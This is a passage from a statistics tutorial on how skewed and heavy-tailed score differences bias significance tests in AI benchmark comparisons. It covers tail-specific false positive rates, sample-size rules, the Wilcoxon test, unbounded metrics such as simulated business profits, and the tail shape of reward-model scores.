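Positive skewness in A's score minus B's score means A has a few large wins and many small losses. The earlier example, in which A gains 0.9 on one item in ten and loses 0.1 on the others, is an extreme case. If the models are equally good but the benchmark contains fewer of A's large wins than usual, A's average lead is negative and the estimated standard error is too small. Together, these errors put the t-statistic far out in the left tail.

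If the benchmark contains more of A's large wins than usual, A leads, but those wins also inflate the standard error and keep the t-statistic moderate. False positives therefore tend to favour B, which wins often but narrowly.

More data doesn't weaken the link between the average and its estimated standard error. In large samples, the correlation between the average and the estimated variance is $\gamma/\sqrt{\eta+2}$, which doesn't depend on $n$. For the exponential distribution, a common model of waiting times with skewness 2 and excess kurtosis 6, the correlation is 0.71. It is exactly 1 for differences that take only two values, as in the 0.9-and-0.1 example. The estimated standard error does vary less as $n$ grows.

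Estimating the standard error reverses the direction of the bias and makes it larger. When the standard error is known, positive skewness inflates the right tail, as in the one-sided tests that Derumigny and colleagues analyse, and the factor at the 1.96 cut-off is $z^2-1=2.8$. When it is estimated, the left tail grows instead, and the factor is 8.7, about three times as large. A histogram of simulated averages would still have a longer right tail, so it is a misleading guide to where false positives will occur when the standard error is estimated.

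### How many items make the shift small?

To keep the error in each tail below some tolerance $\epsilon$, set the shift equal to $\epsilon$ and solve for $n$:

$$n\ge\left(\frac{\gamma\,(2z^2+1)\,\varphi(z)}{6\,\epsilon}\right)^2.$$

Hesterberg allows each tail to be off by a tenth of its nominal 2.5 per cent, or 0.25 percentage points. This requires $1{,}145\gamma^2$ items, which is 4,578 for exponential data. In simulations the requirement was 4,815, and Hesterberg advises replacing the textbook minimum of 30 observations with 5,000. The simulated figure is higher because the second-order term raises both tails, including the one that is already inflated. Including that term in the calculation gives about 4,900.

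Other published rules look much more lenient. *Bounds for the Sample Size to Justify Normal Approximation* (Hoglund, 1991) requires $286\gamma^2$ observations. *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2014) recommends $355\gamma^2$ users in each group of an online experiment, a rule derived from simulations by Dennis Boos and Jacqueline Hughes-Oliver.

| Rule | Error allowed in each tail | Items needed | Skewness 0.5 | Skewness 2 | Skewness 3 |
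|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoglund | 0.5 points | $286\gamma^2$ | 72 | 1,144 | 2,574 |
| Kohavi and colleagues | 0.5 points | $355\gamma^2$ | 89 | 1,420 | 3,195 |
| Hesterberg | 0.25 points | $1{,}145\gamma^2$ | 286 | 4,578 | 10,300 |

Most of the disagreement comes from the tolerance. Hesterberg's and Hoglund's rules use the same formula, but Hesterberg's tolerance is half as large, which quadruples the number of items required. The 355 rule has the same tolerance as Hoglund's, but it is based on simulated error rates, which include the effect of the higher-order terms. For exponential data, the second-order term alone raises the requirement from 1,144 to about 1,320, more than half of the way to the 355 rule's 1,420.

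Rules that limit only the total error require far fewer observations. The statistician William Cochran suggested $25\gamma^2$ as a crude minimum sample size for a 95 per cent interval. Hoglund's calculation supports a similar figure if total coverage only needs to be within 1 percentage point of its target. For exponential data and Student's t cut-offs, this takes 90 observations. Getting each tail right within half a percentage point takes almost 13 times as many. An analyst who has checked only total coverage could easily conclude that 100 items are enough.

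*Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) notes that writers on statistics disagree about whether a skewness of 2 is severe. An evaluator can use the formula to calculate the error instead of relying on a label like "severe".

The evaluator has to estimate $\gamma$ from the benchmark, and Hesterberg notes that the simple estimate is biased towards zero. A short benchmark may contain none of the rare large wins that make the true distribution skewed. The sample skewness of $n$ numbers also can't exceed $(n-2)/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 6.9 for 50 items. A low estimate on a small benchmark is therefore only weak evidence that skewness is low, though a high estimate is still a good reason for concern.

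### Which comparisons are skewed?

When two equally good models answer the same items and each answer is scored right or wrong, the score differences have no skewness, so skewness does not distort the false positive rate. The remaining errors arise because the difference in the number of correct answers can only change by whole numbers, as described earlier.

With partial credit, two models can have equal averages but different patterns of wins. For example, one coding agent might fail outright on a few tasks and score slightly higher than the other on all the rest. Equal averages guarantee symmetric score differences only if the models are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their names would leave the joint distribution of their scores unchanged. Two runs of the same model meet this condition, but two different models might not.

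Partial credit in coarse steps also brings back some of the jumps. In Hoglund's expansion for a known standard deviation $\sigma$, scores spaced $h$ apart add an error of up to $\varphi(z)h/(2\sigma\sqrt n)$ to each tail. For 50 items scored in steps of 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.3, this is about 0.3 percentage points, a quarter of the 1.2-percentage-point shift from a skewness of 1.

Differences between right-or-wrong scores can be skewed when the test isn't about a gap of zero. Suppose a developer wants to show that a compressed model is less than 2 points worse than the original. The developer runs a margin test, whose null hypothesis is that the compressed model is exactly 2 points worse. If the two models disagree on 4 per cent of items, the earlier formula for right-or-wrong differences gives a skewness of −2.2. This enlarges the tail that leads to approval, so on 500 items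 a one-sided test with a nominal level of 2.5 per cent would approve a model at the margin about 3.3 per cent of the time. The bias favours the developer, and because the test uses only one tail, no opposite error offsets it.

### Unequal group sizes

Skewness also matters when the two models answer different sets of items, as when an evaluator compares a published score on 1,000 questions with a cheaper run on 200 others. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Normality*, study this case for online experiments, where companies often show a new feature to far fewer users than the old one. Their first theorem gives the skewness of the difference between two independent averages. In terms of the group sizes $n_A$ and $n_B$, it is

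$$\gamma_D=\frac{\gamma_A\sigma_A^3/n_A^2-\gamma_B\sigma_B^3/n_B^2}{\left(\sigma_A^2/n_A+\sigma_B^2/n_B\right)^{3/2}}.$$

Their second theorem replaces $\gamma/\sqrt n$ with $\gamma_D$ in the tail formula. The left and right tails of Welch's t-test (the version that allows unequal variances) then shift by equal amounts in opposite directions, while the total error shrinks like $1/N$, where $N$ is the combined sample size. If the two groups have the same size and distribution, the difference has no skewness because the two terms in the numerator of $\gamma_D$ cancel. If one group is five times as large as the other, the smaller group gets 25 times the weight because the group sizes are squared in the numerator.

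This affects ordinary accuracy scores too. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time has item scores with a skewness of −2.7. Suppose model A answers 1,000 questions, model B answers 200 others, and both have a true accuracy of 90 per cent. Then $\gamma_D$ is 0.14 and each tail shifts by 1.2 points. The false positive rate is 3.7 per cent in B's favour and 1.3 per cent in A's. B benefits from its smaller sample because a lucky score near 100 per cent also lowers its estimated variance. If both models' answers to a shared set of questions are available, a paired test on those questions avoids the problem.

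Gong and colleagues tested the theory on lognormal data (numbers whose logarithms are normally distributed) with a skewness of 6.2. They drew both groups from the same distribution, made the treatment group five times the size of the control group, and repeated the experiment 10,000 times at each of seven sample sizes. With 1,500 observations in total, a nominal 5 per cent test wrongly favoured the treatment 5.0 per cent of the time and the control 1.2 per cent of the time. The total false positive rate, 6.2 per cent, was close to the nominal rate even though errors favouring the treatment were about four times as common as errors favouring the control.

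They also derive two minimum sample sizes for keeping each tail within 1 percentage point of 2.5 per cent. The first uses only the skewness and gives 8,712 observations for this experiment. The second also uses the kurtosis and gives 5,986, which they present as more precise.

The lower threshold of 5,986 observations is not enough, because at that size the expansion brings only the smaller tail within 1 percentage point of 2.5 per cent. The second-order term raises both tails here, which moves the smaller tail closer to 2.5 per cent and the larger one further away. By the same expansion, the larger tail needs about 11,000 observations to come within 1 point. In the simulation, the larger tail was 0.9 points too large at 5,988 observations, 1.1 at 9,504 and 0.6 at 15,090, each with a standard error of about 0.2. These results are too noisy to settle the exact threshold, but they give no reason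 to go below the first threshold.

The same pattern appeared in real user data on the number of videos published, which had a skewness of 14.9. With 9,000 users split five to one, the false positive rates in the two tails were again 5.0 and 1.2 per cent, and the skewness-only threshold was 51,094. For some measures, such as the number of virtual gifts a streamer receives, Gong and colleagues put the requirement at hundreds of millions of users. A bounded benchmark score is unlikely to need samples that large unless almost all the items are ties. Gong and colleagues also propose a p-value that corrects for skewness.

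One of Hesterberg's examples shows how much the choice of standard error can matter when group sizes are unequal. A New York regulator tested at the 1 per cent level whether Verizon repaired phone lines more slowly for its competitors' customers than for its own, with large penalties at stake. In one comparison, 23 repairs for competitors' customers averaged 16.7 hours and 1,664 repairs for Verizon's own customers averaged 8.4. Repair times are strongly skewed to the right. A permutation test, which repeatedly reassigns the labels at random to see how large a gap chance produces, gave a one-sided p-value of 0.017.

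The ordinary t-test, which pools the two groups' variances, gave a p-value of 0.0045, and Welch's test gave 0.030, so only the pooled test would have counted against Verizon. The two tests err in opposite directions, as the formulas predict. The pooled standard error comes almost entirely from the 1,664 repairs and hardly depends on the other 23, so it acts like a known standard error, and the test statistic has a heavier right tail than the test assumes. Welch's test relies on the spread of the 23 repairs, so its statistic has a lighter right tail than the test assumes.

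### How skewed are real benchmark differences?

Search-engine research has the best data on this question. Its benchmarks score systems on each search topic from 0 to 1, depending on how well they rank the documents, so partial credit is the norm. Urbano (2026), in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, collected 1,209 sets of results from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. Urbano paired systems within the same edition, which gave 53,703 sets of paired differences, and calculated the skewness of each set at 50 topics, a typical benchmark size.

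The median absolute skewness was about 0.5, rising to about 1 at the 75th percentile, 1.5 at the 90th, 3 at the 99th and 5 at the 99.9th. Samples of 50 from a normal distribution would have a median of about 0.2 by chance. Heavy tails can also produce high sample skewness even when the underlying distribution is symmetric, but Urbano found more skewness than symmetric distributions with equally heavy tails would give. The largest values, around 7, are the maximum possible for 50 observations and occur only when 49 of the differences are identical and a single topic separates the systems.

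These percentiles describe all pairs of systems, including many that differ in quality. A false positive rate concerns only pairs that don't differ, and these could be less skewed, since a real difference can itself create skewness. So the percentiles give a reasonable range to test, but they don't show how often equally good systems have a given skewness.

Urbano ran the t-test on simulated differences with a true mean of zero at each of these levels of skewness, with 100,000 samples per condition. With 50 topics, the false positive rate was 5.2 per cent at the median skewness of 0.5 and 5.4 per cent at a skewness of 1. It rose to 7.5 per cent at a skewness of 3 and 9.8 per cent at 5. With 500 topics, even a skewness of 5 gave only 5.8 per cent. Urbano concludes that the t-test is robust for most search comparisons, which is correct for the total error rate.

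Urbano doesn't split these rates by direction, but Gong and colleagues found most of the problems in that split. In the table below, the two tails add up to Urbano's measured rate, and the difference between them is an approximation from the tail formula.

| Skewness | Topics | Measured total | Larger tail | Smaller tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 50 | 5.4% | 3.9% | 1.5% |
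| 1.5 | 50 | 5.8% | 4.7% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 500 | 5.4% | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 500 | 5.8% | 4.8% | 1.0% |

With 50 topics and a skewness of 1.5, the total false positive rate is less than 1 point too high, but false positives are about four times as common in one direction as in the other. At a skewness of 3, the formula shifts each tail by 3.6 points, but the tail that shrinks starts at only 2.5 points. The expansion is therefore no longer accurate, though nearly all of the 7.5 per cent must be in one direction.

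*Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* (Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic, 2019) covered more than 500 million p-values on simulated search data and included one-tailed tests. So it would be easy to split the newer simulations by tail too.

The bias is modest for a typical pair of systems. At the median skewness, a benchmark of 50 topics gives tails of about 3.2 and 2.0 per cent, and accounting for this would change few conclusions at the 5 per cent level. The bias matters more when one team runs many comparisons against the same kind of competitor, because the errors are then all in the same direction.

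### The Wilcoxon test

Researchers who notice that their differences are skewed often switch to the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, and about a quarter of papers at the main search conferences use it. The test ranks the differences by absolute size, from 1 for the smallest to $n$ for the largest, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. It doesn't assume a normal distribution, so many textbooks present it as the safe choice when the data aren't normal. Urbano reviewed 25 textbooks and found that about half omit the test's assumption of symmetry.

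When score differences are skewed, the Wilcoxon test's false positive rate rises as the benchmark grows. In Urbano's first demonstration, where the true mean difference was zero, the test rejected the null hypothesis 11.7 per cent of the time with 50 topics, 62.9 per cent with 500 and 100 per cent with 5,000. The t-test's rates on the same data were 5.6, 5.2 and 5.0 per cent. Even at the median skewness in the TREC data, the Wilcoxon test's false positive rate was 84 per cent with 5,000 topics.

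These numbers can be explained by the fact that the rank sum equals the number of pairs of items (counting each item paired with itself) whose two differences add up to more than zero. About half of all pairs qualify if the differences are symmetric around zero, but if they are skewed with a mean of zero, the share is some other number $\theta$, and adding items only makes the estimate of $\theta$ more precise. The rank sum lies about $\sqrt{3n}\,|\theta-\tfrac12|$ standard errors from the value expected under symmetry. With $\theta=0.44$, that distance is 0.7 with 50 items, 2.3 with 500 and 7.3 with 5,000, which would produce rejection rates of about 11, 64 and 100 per cent. A share only 6 percentage points away from one half is therefore enough to account for Urbano's results.

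The t-test avoids this because its numerator averages zero when the models are equally good. Skewness affects only the shape of its distribution, and by the central limit theorem that effect shrinks toward zero as the sample grows.

Others have recommended the Wilcoxon test on the basis of simulations. In *Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, Parapar, Losada and colleagues generated results from statistical models of search systems' scores, so they knew which systems really differed. The Wilcoxon and sign tests (the sign test counts only which system scored higher on each topic) detected more real differences than the t-test and the permutation test, with good false positive rates. In *Testing the tests*, Parapar, Losada and Barreiro (2021) simulated whole rankings, and according to Urbano the results also favoured the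 Wilcoxon test. As Urbano describes their position, a test that finds more real improvements is worth having even if its false positive rate is slightly too high.

Urbano's explanation for the conflict is convincing. To simulate two systems with no difference, Parapar and colleagues generated both from the same model. This made the systems exchangeable, so their differences were symmetric, as the Wilcoxon test requires. Urbano's simulated systems were equal only on average, so their differences could be asymmetric. The trade-off argument doesn't hold without symmetry, because the extra power doesn't justify a false positive rate of 63 per cent.

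Both results are correct for the hypotheses they test. A developer who reruns training with a new random seed and asks whether anything at all has changed can reasonably start by assuming exchangeability, under which the Wilcoxon test is valid. Someone comparing two different models to see which has the higher average has no reason to assume symmetry.

The dispute disappears on benchmarks that score each answer as right or wrong. Every non-zero difference has the same size, so all the ranks are tied, and after the zeros are dropped, the Wilcoxon test gives the same z-score as McNemar's test.

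With partial credit, the Wilcoxon test can favour the model with the lower average. In the 0.9-and-0.1 example, the models are equally good, but the score differences add up to a positive number in only 19 per cent of pairs of items, so on 100 items the result would almost certainly be significant in B's favour. If A's large wins grew from 0.9 to 0.95, A would have the higher average, but the ranks would not change and the test would still favour B.

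## What happens when scores are heavy-tailed or unbounded?

Partial credit limits how much one item can change an average, but many other AI metrics have no such limit. A reinforcement-learning agent's return over an episode can be very large, and so can the profit of a simulated business or the output of a reward model, a network that scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Completion times, costs and speed-up ratios cannot fall below zero but have no natural upper limit. On any of these metrics, one run can contribute more to the average than all the others combined.

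*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had 16 models each run a simulated software company for 500 days. Every company started with $1 million, and the score was its final cash. Success compounds in the simulation because existing customers and a good reputation bring in new customers. Each model played three times. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished one run with $11.3 million and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. Claude Fable 5 reached $12.6 million in its best run and went bankrupt in another.

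The results table gives final cash only for each model's best run, but if bankruptcy counts as zero, we can reconstruct all three scores for a model that went bankrupt twice. GPT-5.6 Sol scored $11.3 million, 0 and 0. Its mean and standard error are both $3.8 million, so a test of the mean against zero gives a t-statistic of 1 and a p-value of 0.42. GPT-5.5 also survived once, with $33,260. GPT-5.6 Sol's best run ended with 340 times as much cash, yet the t-statistic for the difference between the two models' means is only 1.0.

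The table also shows that GPT-5.6 Sol's companies survived 294 days on average, with a standard deviation of 145.7. Since one of the three runs lasted the full 500 days, the usual formula, which divides by $n-1$, would give at least 178, so Chen and colleagues must have divided by $n$. A standard error calculated from the printed figure would be 18 per cent too small.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an older benchmark, gave each model five attempts at running a simulated vending machine with $500 of starting money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average net worth was $2,218 and o3-mini's was $907. Backlund and Petersson call this a significant lead, but only three of Sonnet's runs made money, so those three must have averaged about $3,370. Even if all three had ended with the same net worth, the standard error of Sonnet's mean would be $706, and the t-statistic for the lead couldn't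 exceed 1.8.

### The tail index

How badly the normal approximation fails depends partly on how quickly extreme values become rare. In many heavy-tailed distributions the probability of exceeding a large value $w$ follows a power law,

$$P(W>w)\approx (w/\sigma)^{-1/\xi},$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ is the tail index. If $\xi$ is 0.25, doubling the threshold divides the probability by 16. If $\xi$ is 0.5, doubling it divides the probability by only 4. The third moment is finite when $\xi$ is below 1/3, and the variance is finite when $\xi$ is below 1/2. Müller (2020), in *A More Robust t-Test*, reviews how fast the t-statistic approaches a normal distribution in these cases.

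| Tail index | Finite moments | Error of the normal approximation | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Mean, variance, third moment | Shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as much |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | Mean, variance | Shrinks like $n^{-(1/(2\xi)-1)}$ | 16 times as much at $\xi=0.4$, 512 times at $\xi=0.45$ |
| 1/2 to 1 | Mean only | Does not vanish | No amount is enough |

The skewness formulas in the previous section apply only if the third moment is finite. An analyst can always calculate a sample's skewness, but when the third moment is infinite, the result doesn't settle on any value as the sample grows.

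When the variance is infinite, the central limit theorem no longer holds. The deviation of the total from its expected value grows like $n^{\xi}$ instead of $\sqrt n$, and after division by $n^{\xi}$ it tends to a stable law, a distribution that keeps its shape, apart from location and scale, when independent copies are added. The normal distribution is the only stable law with finite variance, and the others keep a power-law tail however many runs go into the total. The average still converges to the true mean if $\xi<1$, but slowly. With $\xi=2/3$, halving its typical error takes eight times as many runs instead of four times as many. Above $\xi=1$ there is no mean to estimate. The standard deviation computed from a sample can't show that the variance is infinite, because it is always a finite number.

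Most AI metrics technically have finite variance, because time limits and spending caps eventually stop every run. Chen and colleagues estimate that no company in their simulation could finish with more than about $2.2 billion. That ceiling is 174 times the best result of any model, which is too high to make an average of three runs normally distributed. In practice, the distribution of the average depends on how the tail behaves over the range that the runs can plausibly reach.

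### One extreme run

Suppose models A and B play the same ten business scenarios, and A's profit minus B's, in thousands of dollars, is −1, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. The mean is 2.0, the standard error is 0.58 and the t-statistic is 3.5, so p = 0.007. Now suppose A wins the last scenario by 55 instead of 5. The mean rises to 7.0, but the standard error rises to 5.4, so the t-statistic falls to 1.3 and A's larger lead is no longer significant (p = 0.22).

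If one value $M$ is much larger than the rest, the mean of $n$ runs is about $M/n$. The squared deviations add up to about $M^2(n-1)/n$, so the standard error is also about $M/n$. The t-statistic therefore approaches 1 regardless of the number of runs, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol.

An extreme value pulls the t-statistic towards 1 or −1, inside the cut-offs. When huge wins are equally likely for either model, the t-test therefore gives slightly fewer false positives than its nominal rate, but it also misses real differences. Müller simulated samples of 50 from a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is symmetric but has an infinite third absolute moment. A nominal 5 per cent t-test rejected 4.7 per cent of the time. He also cites a 2005 proof by Bakirov and Székely that the 5 per cent t-test stays valid in samples of any size from a class of symmetric distributions that includes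 every t-distribution, however heavy its tails.

### When the large values are missing

A heavy tail on only one side causes much worse errors. Müller's simulations used 20,000 samples per condition, all from distributions with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. The table gives the t-test's false positive rates at a nominal level of 5 per cent.

| Distribution | 50 observations | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
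| Normal | 5.0% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Symmetric t, three degrees of freedom | 4.7% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| Log-normal | 10.0% | 8.2% | 5.9% |
| Pareto, $\xi=0.4$ | 13.6% | 11.5% | 7.9% |
| Mixture: 95% narrow normal, 5% log-normal | 18.8% | 15.4% | 9.6% |

The mixture resembles a benchmark on which two models nearly tie on most items and one of them occasionally wins by a lot. It has the worst false positive rate in the table, although all its moments are finite. The tail index describes what happens in the limit, so a low one doesn't guarantee that 50 or even 500 items are enough.

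The cause is easy to calculate for the Pareto distribution, a pure power law above some minimum. With $\xi=0.4$ and a minimum of 1, the true mean is 1.67, and the largest 2 per cent of values contribute almost a tenth of it. About 36 per cent of samples of 50 contain none of these values, and their averages are typically 0.13 too low. The missing values also produce much of the variance, so the estimated standard error in these samples is only about 0.09, compared with a true value of 0.21. The true mean is about 1.4 estimated standard errors above the sample average, and a 95 per cent interval misses it in roughly three of every ten such samples. These samples account for most of the 13.6 per cent.

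When scores have a long right tail, the sample average is usually too low. An agent whose cost per task is distributed this way will look cheaper than it is until the sample includes a very expensive task. Comparisons between models can mislead in the same way when one model uses risky strategies and the other uses safe ones, because there is then little reason to expect the score differences to have symmetric tails.

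### A simulation with heavy tails on both sides

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) tests paired comparisons of machine-translation systems under heavy tails. It studies prediction-powered evaluation, which combines a few human ratings with automatic scores for many more items. The automatic scores reduce the variance, and the human ratings correct the bias in those scores.

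Gao and colleagues simulated items that each had a human score difference and an automatic one. They drew these pairs from a two-dimensional t-distribution with a mean of zero, unit variances, a correlation of 0.3 or 0.7, and 3, 10 or infinite degrees of freedom (infinite gives the normal distribution). They used 800 items without human ratings and between 20 and 200 with them. Over 10,000 trials per condition, they compared the paired Z-test, which uses the normal cut-off, with a permutation test that randomly flips the signs of the differences 1,000 times. Both tests were one-sided at the 5 per cent level.

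With human ratings alone, the Z-test's false positive rate never exceeded 5.9 per cent, and the permutation test's stayed very close to 5 per cent. Heavy tails probably explain little of the Z-test's excess over 5 per cent. Even with 20 normally distributed differences, using the normal cut-off of 1.645 instead of Student's 1.729 gives a rate of 5.8 per cent, and the simulation error is about 0.2 percentage points.

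The prediction-powered Z-test did much worse. With 20 human ratings and a correlation of 0.7, it wrongly rejected the null hypothesis 12.3 per cent of the time under the heaviest tails and 10.4 per cent of the time on normal data, so the tails added only about 2 percentage points. Most of the error came from estimating two variances and a covariance from little data. When Gao and colleagues supplied the true values instead, the rates at 20 ratings were between 4.1 and 5.2 per cent, compared with 4.8 to 5.1 per cent for the permutation test.

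These results are reassuring only for symmetric tails. Flipping signs is valid only if the differences are symmetric around zero when there is no true gap, so Gao and colleagues simulated data that met this condition, which Müller's one-sided distributions don't.

### Why no test works for every distribution

Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that no useful test of a mean exists without some restriction on the tails.

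The argument is short. Suppose a test's false positive rate is at most 5 per cent for every distribution with a mean of zero. Let $G$ be a distribution of score differences with a positive mean, so that A really is better. Now construct a second distribution, $G^*$, which draws from $G$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise returns an enormous loss, just large enough to bring the mean down to zero. A sample of $n$ differences from $G^*$ contains no such loss with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, and it is then indistinguishable from a sample from $G$. So

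$$0.05\ \ge\ P_{G^*}(\text{reject})\ \ge\ (1-\varepsilon)^n\,P_G(\text{reject}).$$

The loss can be as large as necessary, so $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like. The probability of rejecting under $G$ therefore can't exceed 5 per cent either, which means the test is no more likely to detect a real difference than to report a false one.

Assuming that all moments are finite doesn't help, because $G^*$ can have finite moments too. Confidence intervals have the same problem. According to *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016), any interval for the mean that is certain to have finite length has a worst-case error probability of one.

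This doesn't contradict the central limit theorem. For any single distribution with finite variance, the t-test becomes accurate once the sample is large enough, but no one sample size is large enough for all such distributions. In CEO-Bench, a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching the $2.2 billion ceiling would add $2.2 million to a model's expected cash, but 90 per cent of the time none of 100 runs would reach it.

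An evaluator therefore needs a restriction on the score distribution that doesn't come from the data. Known limits on the score, such as 0 and 1, provide one. An upper limit on some moment also works, but *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) explains that the evaluator must know its value. Müller instead assumes that the extreme tails roughly follow a power law.

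The version of the theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers outcomes with no limit in either direction, but costs and completion times can't be negative. This makes it possible to show that their mean is above a given value, though not that it is below one. If an agent's mean cost per task is at most $10, then by Markov's inequality a task costs $200 or more at most 5 per cent of the time. A single randomly chosen task that costs $200 is therefore significant evidence that the mean is above $10. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) develops tests that need only non-negative data and work even when the variance is infinite.

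We still cannot establish the opposite claim, that the mean cost is below some figure. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, aims to show that no useful upper confidence bound exists for the mean of non-negative data without further restrictions. The difference between two agents' costs is unbounded in both directions, so the full theorem applies to a cost comparison.

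### Averages that limit the tail

Evaluators can avoid the problem by reporting a statistic other than the plain mean. In the ten scenarios above, the extreme win barely changes the alternatives.

| Summary of the ten differences | Largest win is 5 | Largest win is 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Mean with differences clipped at 10 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Interquartile mean | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Median | 2.0 | 2.0 |

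Clipping replaces every difference above 10 with 10. In the second column, this raises the t-statistic from 1.3 to 2.6, so A's lead is significant again. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the values (here two at each end) and averages the rest, so it uses more of the data than the median does. In 2021, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues recommended it for reinforcement learning, where researchers often have only a few runs per task.

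The mean and median can rank models in opposite orders. In CEO-Bench, Qwen 3.7 Max never went bankrupt, but its best run ended with only $365,346. GPT-5.6 Sol's mean cash is more than ten times as high as Qwen's, but its median is zero, so Qwen has the higher median. An investor who backs 100 such companies earns roughly 100 times the mean and should prefer GPT-5.6 Sol, if its three runs are representative. Someone with one company may reasonably prefer Qwen. For API costs, the mean is usually the right summary, since the total bill is the mean cost times the number of tasks.

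Chen and colleagues use each model's best run as its headline score. The best of many runs tends to be higher than the best of three, so these scores are comparable only between models with the same number of attempts.

Averaging logarithms works well for ratios. Suppose program A is ten times as fast as program B on one task and a tenth as fast on another. The average speed-up of A over B is (10 + 0.1)/2 = 5.05, and so is the average speed-up of B over A. The average logarithm of the speed-ups is zero, which correctly treats the programs as equal. The average logarithm measures typical proportional change, though, and is undefined if any score is zero. A common workaround is to add a constant to every score first, but the choice of constant can determine the result. For GPT-5.6 Sol's three scores, adding $1, averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about $224, while adding $1,000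 gives about $21,450.

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar transformation to reward scores when it tests whether disturbances such as typos make reward models less reliable. It uses the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, to convert the gap between the scores of a preferred and a rejected answer to a confidence between 0 and 1, then compares confidence before and after the disturbance. This removes the heavy tail but also gives less weight to changes in large gaps. Confidence falls by only 0.007 if the gap shrinks from 10 to 5, but by 0.23 if it shrinks from 1 to 0. The transformation therefore works for checking whether the reward model still prefers the right answer, but not for measuring how far its scores move.

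Ignoring the tail is a mistake when rare failures are the main concern. Nitsure and colleagues proposed in 2024 to rank models partly by the average of their scores beyond a chosen quantile, because they think average win rates make risky models look better than they are. This tail average uses only a small fraction of the runs, so its sampling distribution is further from normal than that of the ordinary mean.

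### How heavy are the tails of reward scores?

Researchers have studied the tails of reward-model scores more than those of most other AI metrics, because developers select and train on high scores. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. *Whether or Where?* (2026) treats that score as true quality plus an error. If the error has a power-law tail, the winner for large N is usually the answer with the largest positive error, and its expected quality falls back to that of an unselected answer. If the error is normally distributed, increasing N keeps improving expected quality, but more and more slowly.

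*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) summarises early measurements that Kwa and colleagues made in 2024. They had proved that heavy-tailed errors could let a model in training reach arbitrarily high reward scores while barely changing its behaviour overall. They then examined two reward models, based on Pythia-1.4B and Starling-7B, using the Hill estimator, which calculates a tail index from the largest observations, and a search for inputs that produce extreme scores. They concluded that the tails were light in practice. If so, average rewards over a few hundred prompts should be close to normal for those two models.

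The evidence is limited because tail indices are hard to estimate. *Tail-Shape Estimation* points out that Kwa and colleagues didn't check whether their estimates changed with the definition of the tail. It also gives the large-sample standard error of the maximum-likelihood estimate, $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{k}$, where $\xi$ is the tail index and $k$ is the number of observations in the tail. With a true index of 0.4 and 100 tail observations, the standard error is 0.14, so a typical 95 per cent interval runs from 0.13 to 0.67. Depending on where the index falls in that interval, the scores could have a finite third moment, a finite variance but an infinite third moment, or an infinite variance. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 784 tail observations, or about 15,700 scores if the top 5 per cent count as the tail.

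A published tail index may also describe transformed scores instead of the original ones. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) converts each reward $r$, which lies between 0 and 1, to $1/(1-r)$ and then estimates a tail index for each prompt. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the converted values have a tail index of 1 and an infinite mean. The original rewards have a mean of 0.5, and their averages quickly become close to normally distributed.

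*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) has the largest of these measurements, with 10,000 scored responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. Correct responses had higher rewards on average, but incorrect ones could dominate the highest scores. This can happen without power-law tails. Suppose correct answers have normally distributed rewards with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and equally many incorrect answers have normally distributed rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. Incorrect answers are then about 14 times as common as correct ones among rewards above 5. The study's predictions, which use mixtures of normal distributions, matched the observed best-of-N curves, which is some evidence against very heavy tails within a single problem. However, a benchmark average also varies with the choice of problems,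 and 10,000 responses to the same problem can't show how heavy the tail of that variation is.

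## Why do conclusions that rest on far tails fail first?

If a normal approximation gives a tail probability of 0.05 and the true value is 0.051, the error changes almost nothing. If it gives 0.00001 and is too low by the same 0.001, the true probability is about 100 times the reported one. The Berry–Esseen bound limits only the absolute error, so it does not guarantee a small relative error in the far tail. A claim of "one in 100,000" needs that guarantee, meaning the true tail probability divided by the normal one must be close to 1.

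The advice about sample size reverses depending on whether error is measured in absolute or relative terms. Draper and Guo, who prefer absolute error, calculated how many family incomes, with a skewness of 5.1, must be averaged before the normal curve is right to within 0.001. They found that 19,858 are needed at 1.96 standard errors but only 374 at 3.29, and they call it ironic that the stricter cut-off needs less data. This happens because the normal tail beyond 3.29 is just 0.0005, so an error of 0.001 would allow the true tail to be three times that size.

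### How the relative error grows

The Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér worked out in 1938 how the relative error behaves between the centre of the curve and its extreme edge, a range that statisticians call moderate deviations. For differences with skewness $\gamma$ and a known standard error, the leading term is

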